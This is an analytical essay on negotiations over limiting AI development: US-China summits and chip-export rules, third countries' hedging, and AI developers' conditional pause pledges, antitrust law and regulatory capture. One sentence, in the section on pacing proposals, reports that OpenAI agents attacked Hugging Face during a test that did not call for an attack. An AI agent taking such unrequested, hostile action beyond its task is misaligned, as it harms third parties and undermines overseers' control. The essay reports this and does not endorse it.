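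Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced the dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and the channel for AI incidents. They also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer still saw "no specific new AI developments" in the meeting, as Mills' *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports.

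In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Trump said he and Xi favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis". When asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

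The next day, in Washington, Trump announced that the two countries would have "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also told Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations" but that he would oppose rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

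Bessent's claim about military AI is more specific, but his wording varied. He told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second might cover only the launch of an attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how it would monitor compliance.

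| Meeting | What both governments confirm | What rests on one side's account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials discussed AI's risks | Each side's complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A Board of Trade | – |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | The White House says the leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence" |
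| Shenzhen, November 2026 | More cooperation on AI, in general terms | Trump's "joint guardrails"; Bessent's understanding on military decisions |

The incident channel is the most concrete result, but its value depends on details still missing. The Straits Times quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked how the text would define an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power station's network. Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. To convince Beijing, Washington might have to hand over the agent's records, which could reveal how the company's systems work.

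The next US-China AI dialogue is due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Diplomats there will face a trade deadline, because the truce that holds back tariffs and export bans expires on 10 January. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) expect an extension of the truce and little else of substance.

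### Why the two sides talk but accept no limit

The measures agreed so far (a hotline, a dialogue and a promise to keep humans in command of nuclear weapons) do not change who is likely to win an AI race. Powell's condition for failure, a shift in power larger than the gains from agreement, therefore doesn't arise. A cap or a pause could change the odds, and each government has reasons to fear that they would shift against it.

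The United States' alternative to accepting a limit is to keep its lead, which the administration values highly. Trump said in Washington that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to continue at the frontier. On that view, the United States would lose protection as well as profits under a limit, so a government that holds it would need very good terms to accept one.

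The US lead may make it easier to talk, however. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve discussions with China. This is consistent with bargaining theory, because a strong alternative raises the least a party will accept but also means it loses little if the talks fail.

China has less reason to accept a limit if it expects to catch up. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has described Beijing as wary that limits could be a trap. This is an American's account of Chinese thinking, but the suspicion would make sense for any laggard, because a freeze would preserve the leader's advantage and the leader might not keep its side of the bargain later. New US restrictions on China's access to chips gave the suspicion some support in November, when they took effect on the day the presidents met.

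The two governments also disagree about how far behind China is. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best processor they can get under licence, because China is building its own chips. He thought those chips were "probably many years behind". If Chinese officials expect faster progress than Bessent does, each side may overestimate its chance of winning, and there may be no limit that both prefer to racing.

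The small number of orders also fits the theory of outside options. By buying fewer American chips, China gives up computing power now but becomes harder to threaten later. Trump seems to see this, since he said he would sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but added that China would then make its own. Slow sales could have simpler causes, such as a price that Chinese firms thought too high for an ageing product.

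### Chips against minerals

China's best answer to the chip controls is its hold over minerals that American industry needs. It has eased some export restrictions during the truce, but shipments of rare earths remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

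Extending the earlier bargaining example shows why both sides might prefer a truce. There, an embargo on chips lowered the leader's disagreement payoff from 20 points to 15 and the laggard's from 0 to −15, which moved the deal from 60/40 to 65/35. If the laggard retaliates by withholding minerals, which takes 15 points from the leader and 5 from itself, the disagreement payoffs fall to 0 and −20, and splitting the difference gives 60/40 again. Neither side has better terms than before the embargo, and each is 20 points worse off for as long as the talks last.

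A truce saves those points but also removes some of the pressure to reach an agreement. China can continue its research and keep American tariffs down while it talks. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, told Reuters that Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". The United States can also continue its research, so a long negotiation suits both sides better than it would if either were losing ground.

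China has also learned to deliver on its promises in instalments. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said that Beijing would now fulfil its promises "step by step". China is on course to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026, but it has made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it promised. This resembles the staged pause described earlier, in which a side that was cheated lost only one instalment, because China still has concessions to withhold if Washington tightens its chip controls again.

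Neither government has publicly offered to trade chips or minerals for a limit on AI. So far, they have exchanged trade restrictions for trade restrictions, which shows that each can hurt the other, but not that either would use this power to obtain a limit.

### Closing the route through third countries

Until November 2026, American controls on advanced chips applied mainly to shipments. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell processors could rent time on them in a data centre in South-East Asia, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close that route. It places a control on data centres anywhere in the world and tightens licensing for five countries.

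Under the worldwide control, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The control also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and intermediaries that train models on a Chinese company's behalf. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts using them for such a customer. Data centres that already had these customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

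The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

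Chinese firms can therefore still rent a useful amount of computing power. A cluster of 750 H100s could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 16 days at full theoretical speed. The American rule makes it harder for China to train the largest models abroad, but China did not agree to it and it does not restrain American developers, so it is not an agreed limit on both countries.

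The second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, from which the Commerce Department thinks chips are likely to be diverted to China. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report on their shipments. For other recipients, officials will consider how well the country enforces its export controls and how closely it works with the US government. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

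Rented chips improve China's disagreement payoff because Chinese developers can use them while talks continue. If the country leading the AI race cuts off this access, it can therefore expect better terms. It also gains if the talks fail, because its rival is weaker.

The attempt had a predictable side effect. On 12 November, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres before a rule was in place. Companies that expect their position to worsen have a reason to act first, as do states that expect a rival's position to improve.

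China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", because it governs dealings between Chinese firms and other countries. The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet Xi welcomed Trump the following day. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues that reimposing controls on rare earths would destroy the truce, so carrying out China's strongest threat would also harm China.

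### What can the host countries do?

The rule makes a host choose between American chips and large Chinese customers. Suppose American chips are worth 25 points to a country and renting to Chinese companies is worth 10. Before the rule, it could have both. Now it can keep the Chinese customers only by switching to Chinese chips. It will stay with American chips as long as Chinese ones are worth less than 15 points. If American import restrictions would reduce the value of switching by 5 points, Chinese chips would have to be worth more than 20 before it switched.

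If Bessent is right about the quality of Chinese chips, most hosts will comply for now. But the rule also gives hosts a reason to want better Chinese chips, and China more customers to win if its chips improve. A country that had no complaint about American suppliers in October might start testing Chinese hardware in case it can't get a licence.

Some governments had begun to tighten their own supervision. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI processor imports and power use. This could help Malaysian companies obtain licences, since American officials will take a country's enforcement into account. Singapore responded more cautiously and said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

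Friendly relations with Washington did not secure an exemption. Trump signed a provisional trade agreement with Thailand on the trip that took him to Shenzhen, days after the rule had placed Thailand among the five countries. He also said after the trip that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforced that, countries could no longer offer to host American data centres in return for access to American AI, a strategy that Forethought recommends and the United Arab Emirates has used.

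### Align, hedge or pool

American control over AI services can matter to third countries as much as control over chips. The temporary suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the June 2026 directive showed foreign governments and businesses that a US government decision could cut off a service they relied on, even if they had done nothing to provoke it.

Suppose an American model is worth 60 points a year to a country and a free Chinese model is worth 50. If the country relies on the American model alone and loses access, it gets nothing that year. Without a backup, the Chinese model is the better choice once the country thinks the chance of losing access is above about 17%. The country could also use the American model and give up 3 points a year to keep the Chinese one ready as a backup. This is better than relying on the American model alone once the chance of a cut-off is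 above 6%, and switching completely makes sense only above 70%.

Many governments will probably fall in that wide middle range. Hedging also preserves their bargaining power, because both suppliers know these governments could switch. Kazakhstan has hedged by joining both the American-led and Chinese-led groupings, although the State Department's draft letter would make that harder. The November rule puts similar pressure on computing by attaching a condition about Chinese customers to the supply of American chips.

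If a government aligns fully, it may get better access and protection, but it loses the ability to play one supplier against the other. Middle powers that distrust both suppliers can pool their resources, as Britain and its partners plan to do on AI security. A 2025 blueprint from the University of Oxford goes further and describes how several countries could develop advanced AI together. (The middle-power treaty proposal would pool bargaining power instead of computing power, in order to stop a race.)

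Pooling works only if enough countries stay. Suppose an advanced system costs 100 points to build, and each of five countries would gain 30 from having it. None would build it alone. If they share the cost equally, each pays 20 and gains 10 points overall. A superpower could tempt one of them away with a private offer worth 11 points. The other four would then pay 25 each and gain only 5, so an offer of 6 could draw away another. The remaining three would not build the system, because it would be worth only 90 points to them combined. The superpower would have spent 17 points to stop a project that would have given the five countries a net gain of 50.

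The November rule contains licence requirements and a possible restriction on imports, similar to the measures Brookings expected Washington to threaten if middle powers cooperated. Washington aimed them at the diversion of chips to China, not at joint projects, so they do not confirm the prediction. They show, however, that Washington is ready to use such measures against countries that are not its rivals.

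Third countries' choices fit the theory of outside options better than the US-China talks do. Countries that host American chips adjust their rules to keep them, Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings, and Washington tries to make such arrangements exclusive. But these countries bargain mostly over access, investment and trade, and the superpowers' competition for partners has so far affected who gets AI much more than whether anyone slows its development.

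### Domestic politics, trade and friendship

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips in two years. It denies sending chips to China. The Commerce Department issued the chip rule on 16 November.

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, said the controversy had driven the decision. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University also blamed domestic pressure, along with rivalry between departments. There is evidence for the rivalry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured selling chips to China, and his department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to write the rule.

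But American officials and legislators had wanted to close this route before the scandal. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, and the Commerce Department moved against other gaps in its chip controls in June. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) records the protest that followed the June move. The scandal therefore seems to explain well why the rule appeared three days before a summit, but the wish to preserve an American lead better explains the rule's contents.

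Another possible explanation for the talks is that each government wants an AI dialogue mainly because it helps keep a valuable trade truce alive. The dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations, and the same two officials lead both. This explanation fits the evidence at least as well as the idea that the governments are working towards a limit. Any serious bargain over AI development would have to deal with chips. A focus on the truce would explain why the governments have agreed on meetings and a channel, while the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit leaves out chips and rare earths.

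The presidents' relationship matters too. Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem. Garcia Herrero calls Trump "Xi's best option", because Xi hopes Trump will restrain the officials who want tighter controls. A model that treats each country as one decision-maker leaves out this relationship, although Powell's model, in which the faction in power weighs a deal by its own prospects, comes closer.

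An understanding that depends on Trump and Xi personally is also hard to rely on. Democrats won control of Congress in November's elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to push for stricter chip controls when they take their seats in January. Xi has a reason to settle while Trump can still offer something, but also a reason to withhold concessions he could not take back if Congress overruled Trump. In Shenzhen, China gave a warm welcome but made few new commitments, which is consistent with both motives.

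What happens in Miami could help separate these explanations. If Washington relaxed the November rule in return for more rare earths, the rule would look like a bargaining threat. If Washington kept the rule whatever China offered, the rule's purpose would more likely be to protect the American lead or to satisfy Congress. If either side proposed easing chip controls in exchange for inspections or a cap on training, that would be the first sign that they were bargaining over a limit.

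## When do AI developers accept limits?

Governments have not agreed to limit AI development, but several AI companies have asked for limits or offered to accept them. Most of these offers depend on what rivals do.

A developer that dislikes a proposed limit can keep racing, sell to customers or governments that ask less of it, or lobby for weaker rules. A government that wants the limit can buy from another supplier, make restraint a condition of its contracts, or pass a law. When developers bargain with one another, each developer's main alternative to agreeing is to carry on while the others slow down.

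### What a holdout gains

Suppose three developers each earn 30 points a year while all of them race. Each time one pauses, every developer, including the one that pauses, gains 2 points from the reduced danger. The one that pauses loses 1 point from delayed sales and, if any rival continues, another 8 points from customers who switch.

| Who pauses | Each developer that pauses gets | Each developer that continues gets |
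|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 30 |
| One | 23 | 36 |
| Two | 25 | 50 |
| All three | 35 | – |

A developer that pauses alone loses 7 points, and one that continues while the other two pause gains 20. If two developers promise to pause only when the third does too, joining becomes the third's better choice, because it gets 35 points by joining and 30 by refusing. The earlier treaty that needed all ten signatures worked the same way.

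As with that treaty, one party can block an agreement for everyone. A developer that saw no danger in racing would consider only the delayed sales, value a joint pause at 29 points, and refuse it.

### Anthropic ties its restraint to its rivals

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the company's earlier policy, which defined levels of capability and matched safeguards to each. Anthropic committed to pause rather than train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did.

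Anthropic dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

Anthropic now promises to delay its models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until its lead is no longer significant. The second is when it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case, and Anthropic cannot yet match their safety.

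The policy gives no figure for a significant lead. Suppose Anthropic were six months ahead and treated anything under two months as insignificant. If its rivals kept advancing, it could delay for at most four months to work on safety before its lead became insignificant.

The promise to match rivals is easier to escape, because a single careless rival releases Anthropic from it. If each of three rivals independently had a 70% chance of meeting the standard, all three would meet it only 34% of the time. Secrecy weakens both promises, because Anthropic has to act only when it has good evidence about its rivals' models, which they may be hiding.

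In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition. Its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. American politics had turned against regulation. Some safeguards were more than any single company could provide. It cited RAND's judgment that the strongest protection against theft was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

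The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety pledge was worth anything. They had identified a commitment problem, since Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. It can still choose to restrain itself, but the addition gives rivals no further assurance that it will.

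### The calls for pacing

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) contrasts this with a 2023 open letter that asked every lab to stop large training runs for six months. No lab did, and Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

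The following month, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to back an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The signatories disagreed about the remedy. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the tools before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic.

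Anthropic's chief executive made a fuller proposal in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly without halting training. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that did not call for an attack. He proposed that each developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

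Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, which committed them to much less. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported that month.

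| Pledge or proposal | Made by | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Delay models while clearly ahead | Anthropic, February | Its lead remaining significant |
| Delay models to match rivals' safety | Anthropic, February | Every capable rival having strong safeguards |
| Slow down or pause | Anthropic, June | Other frontier developers verifiably doing so |
| Admit embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, September | Nothing |
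| Common limits on the rate of progress | Amodei, September | Other developers and government support |

The unconditional pledge also does the least to slow anyone down, but it is useful because it makes the other pledges possible. In the example, a developer that secretly broke a joint pause would get 50 points if nobody noticed, and 30 if its rivals noticed at once and resumed racing. It gets 35 for complying, so it gains by cheating whenever the chance of detection is below 75%. Evaluators inside each company could raise that chance, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model faster detection makes pacing easier to sustain.

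Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In a joint pause, rivals could penalize a developer that broke the limits by racing again. But until there is a joint pause, rivals have no restraint to withdraw, so Karpf's objection holds.

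It is unclear how far the two companies have carried out this pledge. An October article in IBTimes Australia implied that nobody had yet appointed the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture for such work at $1 billion over five years. The claim comes from an opinion article hostile to Anthropic and needs better support.

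The evidence for short delays is firmer. Amodei wrote in an essay on 30 November that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed its next model's pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) by six weeks. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of a report by the news site Axios, describes the essay. Grande's *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that both companies pointed that day to their own recent decisions to pause testing and releases that fell short of their standards.

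Developers sometimes slow down alone, at least briefly, but they have also kept selling products. Anthropic released a cheap new model, Claude Haiku 5.5, on 7 October, the same day OpenAI began rolling out a GPT-6 interface for ChatGPT.

A longer delay would be harder to justify to investors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while it called for pacing. The sale went ahead in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. If investors expected a pause to reduce the company's value by 1%, they would lose $13 billion.

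### Why competition law makes a joint pause risky

A joint pause would stop developers from losing customers to one another, but they might break American competition law by agreeing to it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, without considering the reasons for them.

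Felstead warns that a court could put a joint pause in this category, because competitors would be promising to stop developing and releasing products. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the American law firm Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument would then succeed as a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members because it said such bidding would endanger the public.

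The legal risk of a pause depends on how developers arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that others pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The table shows Felstead's view of the legal risk for several versions of this pause and for a pause required by law.

| Form of the pause | Legal risk | Does it bind a holdout? |
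|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, since there is no agreement | No |
| Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Moderate | No |
| Developers sign an agreement with one another | High | No |
| A statute requires developers to stop | Largely removed | Yes, within the country |

The features that make a pause believable, such as verification and penalties for defectors, also help a plaintiff prove that competitors had an agreement. Developers therefore face more legal risk as they make a pause more believable.

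A small chance of losing in court can deter developers from joining a pause, because a successful plaintiff can collect three times the harm suffered. If a joint pause would gain a developer 5 points but carry a 10% chance of liability for 20 points of harm, triple damages would cost the developer 6 points on average, more than it would gain. Ordinary damages would cost it only 2.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration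 And Antitrust*, which quotes both, reports that the division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

The sceptics are probably right about most safety work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways for labs to cooperate without restricting what anyone sells, such as testing each other's models, sharing accident reports and sharing computing power for safety research. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for such work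 than the debate suggests.

The 2014 federal statement on cybersecurity that Woodward alluded to as a model reassured companies sharing technical warnings about attacks. It does not settle whether companies may agree on speed by coordinating what they release and when. The Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February 2026, and new guidance could address the question. That guidance would not bind state attorneys general, who can bring their own cases.

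Congress could largely remove the difficulty by requiring developers to stop when their models cross certain thresholds, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### What governments can get from developers

A government that buys AI can bargain over how developers build it and how officials may use it. Its bargaining power depends on the next-best supplier. Suppose a government values one company's model at 60 points and a rival's at 50, at the same price. If the first company insists on a safety condition that lowers its model's value by 8 points, the government accepts, since 52 is still better than 50. If the condition lowers the value by 15 points, to 45, the government switches to the rival. The company could get the government to accept that condition only if the rival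 insisted on it too, which would lower the value of the rival's model to 35 points.

The same comparison applies in reverse when the government asks a developer for restraint. A developer that expects to gain 10 points from a government contract will accept restrictions that reduce its payoff by up to 10 points, unless another customer would replace the government.

A government can also compel developers to accept limits. The June directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect much faster than any treaty could. But that order controlled who could use two models, and the Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises on how companies develop AI.

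On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit. The Associated Press reported that they promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It deals more with how companies supervise themselves than with how fast they develop AI, which helps explain why Meta signed it even though Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown.

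Developers may accept stricter limits in a voluntary accord when the alternative is a strict law. If a developer expected a 30% chance of a law that would lower its payoff by 20 points, it would give up as much as 6 points to prevent the law, but no more than 1 point if the chance were 5%. The US government therefore had little bargaining power as long as developers doubted that it would legislate.

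States have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says it has championed such laws and that its own policy helped inspire them. A developer that already publishes a plan gives up little by supporting such a law, which also makes its rivals publish one. Newer proposals would burden developers more. In November, California unveiled plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs, and Representative Lori Trahan released an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers the risk of AI systems that build their own successors.

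On 30 November, the leading developers asked for stricter rules. Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and suggested that the government have the power to block training or releases. He also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which labs would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

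Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every 180 days and puts each one to work immediately. Requiring a 90-day wait before use would stretch the cycle to 270 days and cut the pace by a third. Three waits would total about nine months, more than the seven-month lead over China that Finke estimates. American developers could accept the rule more easily if Chinese developers also had to wait, but the US-China talks have produced no similar requirement.

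Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". In the three-developer example, a company might want such a law because it would raise each developer from 30 points to 35 without any of them having to pause first and lose customers. A company that asks for a law also loses nothing as long as lawmakers don't pass one. Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

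### Do limits protect the companies that ask for them?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that build many small, specialised models cannot. A $20 million annual audit would take 0.2% of a developer's revenue if it earned $10 billion a year, and half if it earned $40 million.

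Lawmakers could exempt small developers. Anthropic recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens, and in September Amodei wanted regulation to target American frontier companies. But small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. An exemption wide enough to satisfy Sacks might also exempt some of the models that safety advocates worry about.

Large developers may support limits out of self-interest, even though limits cost them money too, because a limit could keep out competitors. If a newcomer would take 6 points from each established developer, a rule that took 2 points from each but kept the newcomer out would leave each of them 4 points better off, even if it made nobody safer.

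Karpf shares Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic's motives but draws the opposite conclusion. He accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and argues that the government should restrain the industry because companies cannot be trusted to restrain themselves.

A developer can make its concern more convincing by accepting a disadvantage that its rivals don't face, since a company that only wanted to block competitors would gain nothing by doing so. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its support for a law that would bind everyone, though a company that is ahead loses little by waiting six weeks.
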